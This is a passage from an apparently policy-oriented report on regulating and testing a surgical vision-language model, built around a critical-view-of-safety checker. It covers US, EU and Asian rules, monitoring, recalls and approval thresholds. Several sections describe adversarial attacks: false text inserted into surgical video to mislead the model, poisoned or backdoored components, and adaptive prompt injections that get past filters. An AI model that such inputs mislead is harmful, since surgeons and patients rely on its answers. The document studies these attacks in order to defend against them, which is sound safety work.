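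The FDA may not adopt the trade anyway. Lenz notes that existing guidance allows data collected after sale to resolve some questions about effectiveness, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

#### Master files for foundation models

To help developers who know little about the VLM they build on, the paper suggests that the model's provider could voluntarily send the FDA a confidential master file. According to Hall Render, the file could cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, safeguards and commitments about updates. With the provider's permission, a device developer could refer to the file in its own application.

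The file would not authorise the model for medical use, and the device developer would still have to prove that its product was safe. It would also fill only part of the gap in the safety case, because FDA reviewers could read about the training data but the developer might not be allowed to. In that case, the developer could not use the information to find hazards or design tests. The paper acknowledges, in words Innolitics quotes, that providers have "limited incentive to disclose". A contract that gives the developer the information directly would be more useful.

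### The European Union

In the EU, a surgical VLM would come under two binding laws, one on medical devices and one on AI.

#### Classification as a medical device

The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) classifies decision-support software mainly under Rule 11. Software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

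The CVS checker informs a decision that can lead to a repair operation, so it belongs at least in class IIb. Class III fits more naturally, since bile duct injury can also kill or do permanent damage. Rule 11 already covers software that only informs decisions, so arguing that the surgeon makes the decision does little to lower the class.

For devices in class IIa and above, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) must assess the product or the manufacturer's quality system. Class III devices generally also require a clinical investigation. Annex I of the regulation contains no test specific to AI, but it requires developers to follow the state of the art in information security and to specify minimum IT measures, including protection against unauthorised access.

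#### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by a notified body. In the Act as adopted in 2024, this includes the CVS checker. Article 15 then imposes several duties:

- The system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
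- The instructions for use must state its accuracy and the measures used to calculate it.
- It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.
- It must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter its use, output or performance by exploiting its weaknesses.

Article 15 is more explicit than the US statute about attacks on AI. Developers must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A false caption in a surgical video is an input designed to cause a mistake, and a hidden trigger in a downloaded VLM would be a tampered component.

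The words "appropriate" and "where appropriate" leave the required level open. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the developer tested the system, along with any known circumstances that could affect that level. A developer whose checker resisted false text in 60% of cases would not automatically be in breach, but would have to justify that level and disclose it to hospitals.

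The Act also helps with the problem that the FDA's master files are meant to solve. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give technical documentation directly to companies that build on those models, although some open-source models are exempt. The documentation doesn't have to include everything a safety case would need.

#### The dates

The Act as adopted set 2 August 2027 as the date on which the high-risk rules would begin to apply to AI in medical devices. Two later proposals from the European Commission concern this date and the rules themselves:

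| Proposal | Effect on a surgical VLM |
|---|---|
| November 2025, on simplifying digital law | Postpones the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| December 2025, on revising medical device law | Moves medical devices to a part of the AI Act where Article 15 does not apply directly |

The difference matters to a developer planning a product for 2028. The first proposal would give more time to meet Article 15. Under the second, comparable requirements would have to come through medical device law. A Commission proposal has no legal force until Parliament and the Council adopt it, and they can change it first. The consolidated texts of both regulations are therefore the only safe source for the date and duties that apply. In either case, the security requirements of the Medical Device Regulation already apply.

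### The United Kingdom, Japan and China

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under regulations from 2002, which predate modern AI and contain no test for attacks on a model. The UK regulator, the MHRA, is using a programme called AI Airlock to examine problems that the existing rules handle badly. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* warns that AI systems may have capabilities beyond those their developers have validated. The fixed question and refusal clause in the CVS checker's intended-use statement address this risk. The report indicates the regulator's thinking but does not create a legal duty.

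Japan has approved AI for use on live surgical video, including Anaut's EUREKA α, which highlights connective tissue during endoscopic operations. EUREKA α is a task-specific model, so its approval is weak evidence that a VLM could meet the same requirements. Japan's essential principles for medical devices also require manufacturers of connected products to manage cybersecurity throughout the product's life.

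The classification rules of China's device regulator generally put AI software in the highest class if it assists medical decisions and its algorithm is not yet well established in medicine. A VLM that advised on the CVS would very probably be in that class. The regulator's 2022 review guideline for AI devices includes robustness in the algorithm's evaluation, and a separate guideline covers network security.

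### What each regime requires on attacks

None of the general rules below sets a minimum accuracy under attack, but a regulator can require a particular result when reviewing an individual product.

| Regime | Requirement on robustness to attack | Legal force | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 524B | Reasonable assurance of security, a plan for vulnerabilities, updates and a list of components | Binding law | None |
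| US, cybersecurity guidance | A threat model, an assessment of exploitability, and fuzz and penetration tests | Final guidance, not binding | None |
| US, January 2025 draft on AI | An explanation of how security tests address risks such as poisoning and evasion | Draft, not binding | None |
| US, August 2026 paper on generative AI | Possible benchmarks that include prompt injection and calibration | Discussion only | None; developers would set pass marks in advance |
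| EU, Medical Device Regulation | State-of-the-art information security and minimum IT measures | Binding law | None |
| EU, AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate resistance to poisoned data, tampered components and deceptive inputs | Binding law, subject to the dates above | None; developers disclose the level they tested |
| Great Britain, 2002 regulations | General safety requirements, with no specific test for attacks on AI | Binding law | None |
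| Japan, essential principles | Cybersecurity management throughout the product's life | Binding | None |
| China, review guidelines | Evaluation of the algorithm's robustness and of network security | Guidance | None |

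## Plan for model changes, monitoring and withdrawal

A regulator authorises the product that the developer tested, but a surgical VLM or its conditions of use can change afterwards, even if the developer changes nothing. The supplier may replace the underlying model, a hospital may buy new cameras or adopt a different technique, or someone may publish an attack that the testers never tried. Lenz points out that US quality rules call for new verification when a design changes after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change.

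The developer needs a plan for model changes, monitoring and withdrawal before the first operation, because some parts cannot be added later. It cannot go back to log past operations or measure how surgeons performed before they had the tool. Suppliers also have less reason to promise notice of changes once a product depends on their model. If the developer waits until after a run of injuries to decide how many should trigger suspension, it will be tempted to set the limit just above the current number.

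### Fix the version and test every change

Suppliers of cloud models often offer a dated version alongside a general name that they redirect to newer versions. The developer of the critical view of safety (CVS) checker should use a dated version, a practice called version pinning. The prompt, frame sampling, thresholds and safeguards also affect the answers, so the developer should give all of these and the model a single release number. The checker should not start if any part differs from that release.

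With an open model, the developer can keep its own copy, which the supplier can't alter or retire. With a cloud model, protection against these changes depends on the contract, and Innolitics advises companies to negotiate early for version pinning and notice of changes. The notice period has to be longer than a full retest. If the supplier gives three months' notice and the retest takes six, hospitals will be without the tool for three months.

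A supplier might also change the model without notice. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a performance test repeated every night would be enough to detect this. Suppose the checker analyses the same 300 stored clips each night and normally gives identical answers. If a hidden change alters 2% of answers, the chance that at least one of the 300 differs is 99.8% (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰). Many VLMs' answers vary from run to run, so the developer would first have to measure the normal variation. The nightly test also can't detect a new camera, because the stored clips come from the old one.

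After any change to the model, the developer should repeat the full accuracy and attack tests, because better accuracy on ordinary images doesn't imply better resistance to attacks. In the SafeMed-R1 experiments, ordinary training made a model more accurate but easier to attack.

An average score can also hide new mistakes. If a new version corrects 20 old errors and makes 10 new ones, its score rises, but surgeons used to the old version won't expect the new errors. Surgeons should therefore review every clip that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Stored clips make this quick. However, a developer who tries five versions on the same clips and keeps the best is choosing partly on luck, so each retest should also include clips from new patients.

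### A change control plan for a new camera

A US developer can ask the FDA to authorise certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans for AI devices. Once the FDA authorises a plan with the device, the developer can make the covered changes without a new application for each, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

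A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, lists as the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. An invented plan for the CVS checker might read:

1. **Modification.** The developer may reset the score needed for "visible" when a hospital uses a new make of camera. The model, the prompt and the intended use stay the same.
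2. **Method.** The checker runs silently at four hospitals that have the camera. For each criterion, the developer uses 149 unmet cases to set the threshold and another 236 to test it. The change goes ahead only if the software wrongly displays "visible" in at most one of the 236, and if the attack tests give results no worse than before.
3. **Impact.** A threshold that is too low gives false reassurance, and one that is too high makes the checker useless. The developer abandons the change if the software confirms fewer than 60% of adequate views. Hospitals with the old camera keep the old threshold.

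The plan removes the need for an application, but it still requires a lot of data. If each criterion is unmet in 30% of operations, collecting 385 unmet cases would take about 1,280 operations. Four hospitals that each perform 300 a year would need just over a year.

Replacing the VLM is harder to plan for, because the developer can't know how a future model will behave. The FDA has not settled the matter. According to Innolitics, the agency asks in its August discussion paper how to handle changes that the model's supplier initiates, and suggests retesting the device on the capabilities tested before its release, possibly under a change control plan. Adding a bleeding alarm to the CVS checker, by contrast, would clearly require a new application, because it would give the checker a new intended use.

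### The TruDi reports

A dispute over a sinus surgery device shows what happens when nobody outside the company can reconstruct a case. The TruDi Navigation System, which is not a VLM, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi now used machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

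Reuters investigated TruDi in February 2026 (republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, all unconfirmed. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for the instruments. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain, another had a punctured skull base, and two had strokes after injury to a major artery.

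Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and the system or its AI.

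The rise in reports is a reason to investigate, but it can't show that AI caused the injuries. Reports rose from eight in three years to 100 in about four, roughly nine times as many per year. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate per operation stayed the same. FDA reports can't rule this out because they don't count operations in which nothing went wrong. They also often lack detail, several may describe one incident, and news of a lawsuit can prompt more of them. The two lawsuits aren't independent evidence, since both concern operations by the same surgeon.

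It is also unclear which part of the device the reports concern. A navigation system must calculate the instruments' position with or without AI, so a wrong position could come from the tracking equipment or from a poor match between the scan and the patient's head. Because of the same gaps, the reports cannot be used to rule out the AI as a cause.

To settle the question, investigators would need a log of each operation with the software version, the AI functions in use, the patient's scan, the raw tracking data, the positions on the screen and the endoscope video. They could then replay the recorded data with the AI switched off. If the displayed position were wrong by five millimetres both with and without the AI, the AI would not be the cause of the error. The video would help show whether the surgeon had relied on the display. To compare injury rates, investigators would also need the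 number of operations performed with each version. Releasing the AI to some hospitals a year before others would have made that comparison much stronger.

### What the CVS checker should log

For every pedal press, the log should contain:

- the release number and the time;
- the exact pictures the model received, its answer and its score;
- the result of each safeguard;
- what the screen displayed, and for how long;
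- the surgeon's monitor video from a minute before the press to a minute after the cut.

The developer should keep the frames the model received, because frame sampling can leave out the moment that explains an error. Keeping the monitor video as well lets the developer compare the two. If the words "No bleeding detected" appear in the model's frames but not in the monitor video, someone has probably tampered with the link. The developer should store the log where an intruder on the hospital network can't rewrite it.

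Storing the model's input is cheap. At three megabytes a press, 15,000 operations a year with one press each produce 45 gigabytes. A bleeding detector that checks 120 separate windows an hour produces 360 megabytes an hour. Protecting patient privacy is harder. The hospital and developer have to agree on who may watch the video and when to delete it.

The log must also include patient outcomes, which the developer doesn't have. A bile leak may appear days after the operation, perhaps at another hospital. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make tech companies responsible for the safety and performance of these products, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for the software, but a developer can't count injuries that hospitals don't report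 to it. The contract should require hospitals to report every bile duct injury and the total number of operations.

### Expert review and limits for suspension

Complaints are a poor way to find false reassurance, because a surgeon who believes the checker when it wrongly answers "visible" has no reason to report a problem. Surgeons therefore need to review a random sample of operations, including those that seemed to go well, without seeing the checker's answers.

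Suppose reviewers assess operations each quarter until they have 150 in which a given criterion was unmet. At a rate of 30%, this takes about 500 operations, or a little over four hours of 30-second clips for each reviewer. The developer suspends the checker if it wrongly displayed "visible" in eight or more of the 150. If the cases are independent, the rule works as follows:

| True rate of wrong "visible" | Chance of suspension in one quarter |
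|---|---|
| 2% (the permitted limit) | 1% |
| 5% | 48% |
| 10% | 99% |

The rule reliably detects a large fault but would often miss a moderate one in the first quarter it occurs. A lower limit would catch more faults but also cause more needless suspensions. Even with a limit of eight, a system exactly at its 2% limit has about a 12% chance of at least one needless suspension a year when three criteria are tested every quarter.

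Faster signals can cover part of the gap. The limits below are examples, for a checker used in 15,000 operations a year at 50 hospitals:

| Signal | Suspend after | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Version differs from the authorised release | One case | At start-up |
| Tampering with the video or the answer | One confirmed case | Same day, with automatic comparison |
| "Cannot assess" results | Twice the usual share over 200 presses | About five days |
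| Bile duct injury after a wrong "visible" | One case, until experts have reviewed it | Days to weeks |
| Wrong "visible" in the expert review | Eight of 150 unmet cases | Up to three months |

If one computer is running the wrong version, only that computer has to stop, but an attack through the update system could reach every hospital. The developer also has to watch for newly published attacks and test them on the current release. If one succeeds, that is a reason to suspend the checker, even if its accuracy on ordinary video hasn't changed.

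During a suspension, the screen displays "AI off". The checker stays off until the developer has found the cause of the fault and the corrected release has passed the full tests. Going back to the previous version is a safe option only if the supplier still offers it and it doesn't have the same fault.

The surgical team must be able to work without the tool on any day. Hospitals could leave the checker off in a randomly chosen tenth of operations. This may limit a loss of unaided skill like the one reported among endoscopists, and it gives the developer a continuous comparison with surgery without AI. Hospitals should also keep their existing precautions, such as the sponge count, so that these are still in place if the product is withdrawn.

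### What recalls show

Many known problems with AI devices have emerged soon after release. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recalls, counting each pairing of a device and a recall number separately. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

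The 43% is a share of recalls, and some devices had several. Most devices (96.6%) had no recall in their first year. Devices with no reported clinical validation had higher odds of recall (odds ratio 2.8), after adjustment for factors such as specialty and company type. This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, because companies that validate their products may differ in other ways. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls.

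A later study gives weaker support for the link between clinical evidence and recalls. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, mostly in radiology, of which companies had recalled 43 by August 2024. Companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment, devices with missing study information had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true difference could be zero.

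Problems with how people used a device were more strongly associated with recall. Companies recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, compared with 31 of the other 872. A surgical monitoring plan should therefore also track how surgeons use the system, including cases where they press the pedal after clipping.

The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. At 15,000 operations a year, surgeons would use a faulty CVS checker in almost 19,000 operations in that time. A problem can lead to a recall only if someone finds it, so a company with poor monitoring may have no recalls.

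### Monitoring in place of evidence before release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Supporters can cite the limits of trials and the harm that delay may do to patients. If the checker halved a rate of one injury per 1,000 operations, each year of delay at 50 hospitals would mean seven or eight avoidable injuries. The American Hospital Association also suggests, according to 24x7, that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance while maintaining safety.

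The objection is that monitoring finds a fault only after it has affected patients, and a cut bile duct can cause permanent harm. Rare faults also take a long time to appear. The formula for error-free tests also gives the number of operations, *n*, needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in a share *p* of them:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

| Failure rate | Operations needed | One hospital (300 a year) | 50 hospitals (15,000 a year) |
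|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 year | 1 week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 years | 10 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 years | 2 years |

These figures assume that someone recognises every failure. If the team recognises only one in ten, detecting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 30,000 operations, and about 30 failures will have happened by then.

Bile duct injuries are even harder to monitor because they also happen without AI. In the earlier hazard example, the checker's fault raised the injury rate from 1 to 1.6 per 1,000 operations. After 10,000 operations, a hospital group would expect 10 injuries without the fault and 16 with it. If it suspended the checker at 16 injuries, it would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm and only a 53% chance of catching the fault. Even these estimates assume that the group knows its normal injury rate exactly.

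The exchange also depends on someone doing the monitoring. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper and that their advice differed widely. According to MedTech Dive, when the agency asked about monitoring AI devices in general, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed universal requirements. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well, but "that's not always happening".

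The FDA may also struggle to check the results. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that one unit lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025 and another lost about a third of its 30 staff. The health department said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any product and is still recruiting.

For the CVS checker, monitoring after release should therefore supplement silent running rather than replace it. Lee and colleagues suggest a useful compromise, a time-limited clearance that lapses unless the company supplies confirmatory data.

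Such a clearance could also limit the number of operations. Suppose silent running missed a fault that makes the checker wrongly approve 10% of incomplete views. Under the hazard example's other assumptions, a first release limited to 500 operations, with expert review before any more, would cause an average of 0.3 extra injuries. An immediate release to 50 hospitals would cause more than two on average in the first quarter, before the first review was complete.

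## Decide what accuracy under attack means for approval

A surgical VLM can do well on ordinary video and badly under attack, and whoever approves it has to decide how much the bad result counts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80% of questions correctly on unaltered clips and 50% when false text appeared throughout the clip. Regulators have not said whether a score that low under attack should block approval, lower a product's overall score or lead to more safeguards. Each option has some support in the literature, mostly from work on other kinds of software, and they can lead to opposite decisions about the same product.

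### Average, minimum or test of the safeguards

One option is to average the two accuracies, weighted by how often attacks happen. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, use this formula for image classifiers:

overall accuracy = (1 − *ρ*) × accuracy on unaltered images + *ρ* × accuracy under attack,

where *ρ* is the share of images that an attacker alters. They note that every defence proposed up to then had made classifiers less accurate on unaltered images. In one example, with small pictures of everyday objects, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The undefended model therefore did better overall as long as attackers altered fewer than about 17% of the pictures.

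In the medical models of Pramana and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.8 points and raised accuracy under attack by 59.4 points, compared with ordinary training. Under the formula, the adversarially trained version has the higher average accuracy only if attackers alter more than 4.5% of images (2.8 / 62.2). Attacks on surgical video are probably much rarer than that, so a hospital that relied on the average would choose the ordinarily trained version, whose accuracy falls to 25% under attack.

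Another option is to require a minimum accuracy under attack, though the proposals described here have not produced an agreed figure. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require attack testing as part of the assessment before sale, but they name no pass mark. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025), a study of skin images, calls for robustness to be a "first-class metric" in FDA approvals. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) recommends that the EU and the FDA write explicit requirements into their laws or guidelines. Sadanandan and Behzadan hope their vulnerability score will help set thresholds for clinical use, but their risk tiers overlap, with "high" running from 11 to 25 and "critical" given as 21.

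*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) instead calls for publishing the conditions under which a system fails. It also acknowledges that its tests may overstate the real risk because they gave the attacker full access to the model.

The remaining option is to treat accuracy under attack as a measure of how well the safeguards work. This is closest to FDA's cybersecurity guidance, which calls for evidence that each risk control works against the threats in the developer's threat model. The guidance doesn't apply this to a VLM's answers, but developers could do so by attacking the complete system and counting the wrong answers that reach the surgeon. A model that is misled by false text half the time could then be acceptable, provided the safeguards withhold nearly all of its wrong answers.

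### What the average leaves out

The following numbers are invented to show how the average works. Suppose that unaided teams miss 5% of some event, such as a bleed, that teams with the tool miss 3%, and that teams with the tool miss 15% during an attack. If attackers reach a share *p* of operations, the tool stops helping on average when

(1 − *p*) × 3% + *p* × 15% = 5%.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (unaided − aided) / (attacked − aided) = (5 − 3) / (15 − 3) = 1/6.

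The tool therefore helps on average as long as attackers reach fewer than one operation in six. If they reach one in a hundred, teams with the tool miss 3.12% of events, well below the 5% that teams miss without it, so approval looks easy when judged by the average.

But the calculation treats attacks as if they struck operations at random. An attacker can wait for the operation, or the minute, in which a wrong answer does the most harm. If a miss in the attacked operations does *w* times the usual harm, the break-even point becomes

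*p* / (1 − *p*) = (unaided − aided) / [*w* × (attacked − unaided)].

With *w* = 1 this is again one in six. With *w* = 10 it is about one in 51.

The average also hides attacks that hit many hospitals at once. Suppose 50 hospitals together have 15,000 such events a year, or about 60 each working day. An attack through a shared software update that lasts three days affects 180 events. That is 1.2% of the year's total, so the average miss rate rises only from 3% to 3.14%. But teams miss 27 events in those three days, compared with nine if they had worked unaided. FDA asks developers to describe separately how a device would withstand an attack that could harm several patients. *Protecting procedural care*, an article on robotic surgery, also warns that one attack might spread to multiple robots. VLM products have an extra weakness because competing companies may build on the same model.

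The biggest gap is that nobody knows *p*. Samsinger and colleagues acknowledge that in practice neither side knows how many inputs an attacker can influence, and the FDA rejects estimates based on past incidents. The 2023 review *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* found no published descriptions of real attacks of this kind in medicine. This is little reassurance, because its authors offered several times to test companies' commercial models against attacks and none agreed.

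The value of *p* also depends on the product. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, a rational attacker compares the reward for success with the cost of trying. A system that is easy to mislead is a better target, so low accuracy under attack could make attacks more common. The break-even share is still worth calculating because it shows how common attacks could become before they cancel out the tool's benefit, but it can't justify approval when *p* is a guess.

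### How many errors get past the safeguards

A silent failure needs two things to go wrong: the attack misleads the model, and no safeguard catches it. In the bleeding test by Zhang and colleagues, false text made Gemini 2.5 Pro miss 23% of bleeds. If a filter caught 90% of attacks, the share of bleeds missed silently would be

0.23 × (1 − 0.90) = 2.3%.

If the attacker adapted and the filter caught only half, the share would be

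0.23 × (1 − 0.50) = 11.5%.

These figures are shares of the bleeds that occur during an attack. They are not injury rates, because the surgeon may see the blood anyway. A detected attack can still cause harm, because the team then has to work without the tool.

The multiplication also assumes that the filter is equally good at catching attacks that mislead the model and attacks that don't. But a false message disguised as an equipment reading, for example, might evade a text filter completely and still mislead the model. The silent-failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how many of the 10% of attacks that get past the filter mislead the model. A tester should therefore run the model and filter together and count silent failures directly.

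The filter's fall from 90% to 50% is a made-up example, but in tests on language models that process text and use tools, adaptive attacks succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that revise themselves after observing the defended system. Averaged across defences, the best attack's success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 points on another. Some defences that looked strong against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) also found that most defences that stopped a fixed attack were weaker against its new attacks, though in a few cases the new attacks did worse than the fixed one. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, report that none of 12 defences withstood strong adaptive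 attacks. None of this work used surgical video, so it supports testing for a large drop but not assuming a particular figure.

The 23% is also uncertain because it comes from only ten clips. Two misses in ten independent clips would have a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 56%. The silent-failure rate could then be from 0.3% to 5.6% with the 90% filter, and from 1.3% to 28% with the weaker one. These ranges would be wider if they included uncertainty in the filter's catch rate.

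### Whether network security is what really matters

An attacker who controls the video could try to deceive the surgeon as well as the model. If the surgeon were deceived, a robust model would be little help, and the hospital would have done better to spend the money on network security.

There is good evidence that altered images can deceive doctors. In *CT-GAN* (2019), researchers used software to add lung cancers to some CT scans and remove them from others, then gave three radiologists 70 altered scans and 30 genuine ones. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients whose scans had an added tumour, and judged 94% of those whose tumour had been erased from the scan to be healthy. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) describes attacks that alter the video a remotely operated surgical robot sends to the surgeon but leave the surgeon's commands unchanged.

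*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes a related argument about attackers' choices. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of designing a subtle sticker. An intruder facing a face-recognition camera and a guard would prefer a disguise that fools both.

The objection is strongest when the surgeon and the model depend on the same video link, as in remote surgery. It is weaker when the surgeon's monitor has its own cable, because an intruder on the hospital network can alter only the model's copy. To deceive the surgeon too, the intruder would have to get into the endoscopy unit and generate fake video, in real time, in which the tissue moves correctly with the instruments. The radiologists in the CT experiment had no instruments in the patient to check the images against.

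The argument that attackers will take the easiest route also supports testing the model. For a surgical VLM, printing "No bleeding detected" on the model's copy of the video is easier than forging live video.

Network security alone isn't enough either. FDA states that no device "is, or can be, completely secure", and an authenticated link can't stop an attacker from adding false text to the video before it leaves the endoscopy unit.

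The objection does change the order of work. The developer should first separate the video the surgeon sees from the copy the model receives, and authenticate both the video and the model's answer. Accuracy under attack then measures how often the model is still right if those protections fail.

### Whether a strict minimum would cost lives

A strict minimum for accuracy under attack might reject a tool that prevents far more harm than attackers could cause with it. In the invented example, the tool cuts missed events across the 50 hospitals from 750 to 450 a year. Suppose a regulator required teams using the tool to miss no more events under attack than unaided teams do. The tool would fail because teams using it miss 15% of events under attack, compared with 5% for unaided teams. Without the tool, the hospitals would miss 300 more events each year.

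Requiring a minimum accuracy under attack could also lead developers to make worse products. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign detector that resists tiny changes calculated to fool it but does worse on ordinary signs. If hardening the surgical tool against attack raised its miss rate in ordinary use from 3% to 4.5%, the tool would prevent only 75 misses a year instead of 300.

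Safeguards outside the model are usually a cheaper way to improve the result. Suppose a filter shuts the tool off in 90% of attacks and 5% of ordinary cases. When the tool is off, the team misses the usual 5%. The ordinary miss rate rises from 3% to 3.1%, so the tool still prevents 285 misses a year. During attacks, the miss rate falls from 15% to 6%, assuming the filter catches harmful and harmless attacks equally well. The break-even share of attacked operations rises from one in six to about two in three. If attackers adapted and the filter caught only half of attacks, the break-even share would still be more than one in four.

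The strict rule would still reject the tool, because 6% is above 5%. This is a good reason not to impose one rule on every product, but it does little to justify waiving attack limits for surgical VLMs now, because nobody has yet shown that they provide the benefit the argument depends on. A developer who wants credit for lives saved has to show first that surgeons do better with the tool than without it.

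Limits should therefore depend on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about robustness tests under the EU AI Act. It contrasts software for tissue slides, where deliberate manipulation is a plausible risk, with software for chest X-rays, where differences between patient populations are the main concern. The two axes of risk in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper also support setting limits by use.

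### A decision procedure

The procedure below is a proposal, not an established standard. It uses the average only as a check and sets a minimum for the complete system, including its safeguards, rather than for the model alone. The percentages are placeholders, and a risk team would have to settle the actual values with surgeons and patients.

1. Show that the tool helps on ordinary video. If teams don't do better with it, stop.
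2. Name the most harmful wrong answer and grade the harm. If the harm is minor and brief, report the results under attack but set no fixed limit.
3. Find out whether the team can check the answer in time, using something the attacker can't alter. Measure how often that check fails.
4. Set the limit for silent failures:

   limit = highest acceptable share of uncorrected errors / share of wrong answers that the check fails to correct.

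5. Let testers who know the safeguards attack the complete system. Compare the limit with the upper confidence bound for their most effective attack.
6. Prevent one intrusion from reaching many hospitals, for example with separate keys and staggered updates. If that is impossible, lower the limit.
7. If the system fails, remove the dangerous message, add an independent check or improve the safeguards, and test again. Repeat the first step too, because safeguards can use up the benefit.

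The limit in step 4 applies to cases under attack and doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. These are the results for two grades of harm:

| Worst harm | Acceptable uncorrected errors | Limit if a check corrects 80% | Limit if nothing corrects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious but treatable | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Permanent or fatal | 2% | 10% | 2% |

The strictest limit under attack is 2%, the same limit the sample critical view of safety (CVS) checker has to meet on ordinary video. When an error could be fatal and nothing else would correct it, the procedure makes no allowance for attacks being rare, because the attacker chooses which cases to attack.

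#### A sponge-count aid

The aid analyzes the video before the surgeon closes the abdomen, and the dangerous error is answering "no sponge visible" when one is there. The harm is serious but usually treatable. Assuming the nurses' count, which doesn't depend on the video, corrects 80% of these errors, the limit is 25%.

That limit applies only if the nurses keep counting as carefully as before. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attack on software that automates counting could lead a team to leave a sponge inside a patient. If the hospital lets the aid replace the count, nothing corrects the aid's errors and the limit drops to 5%. A tired team might shorten the count after seeing even a cautious message such as "no sponge visible", so the developer should remove that message and have the aid display only "possible sponge" or "continue the count".

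An attacker could still trigger the "possible sponge" warning repeatedly. The team would lose time searching, and the patient would spend longer under anaesthetic, but the nurses could check the warning against their count. The developer should report how often this attack works and let the team switch the aid off.

#### A CVS advisor

The CVS advisor's dangerous error is answering "visible" when a criterion is unmet, which can lead to permanent or fatal harm. Only the surgeon's own second look can catch it. If surgeons gave up right answers after wrong advice as often as participants did in the Barrett's oesophagus study (29%), the limit on these errors would be about 7% (2 / 0.29). Nobody has measured this for bile ducts, so it is safer to assume that surgeons would catch none of the errors and keep the limit at 2%.

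No published test gives silent-failure rates for either product. The bleeding figures can stand in for them to show how the procedure works:

| Use | Limit | Filter catches 90% (2.3% silent) | Filter catches half (11.5% silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge aid alongside a full count | 25% | Pass | Pass |
| Sponge aid instead of the count | 5% | Pass | Fail |
| CVS advisor that displays "visible" | 2% | Fail | Fail |

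The same model and filter pass or fail depending on the use. The table compares the limits with single estimates, but step 5 requires upper bounds, which are 5.6% and 28% for ten clips. With those bounds, only the aid used alongside a full count passes, and only if the filter still catches 90% of attacks.

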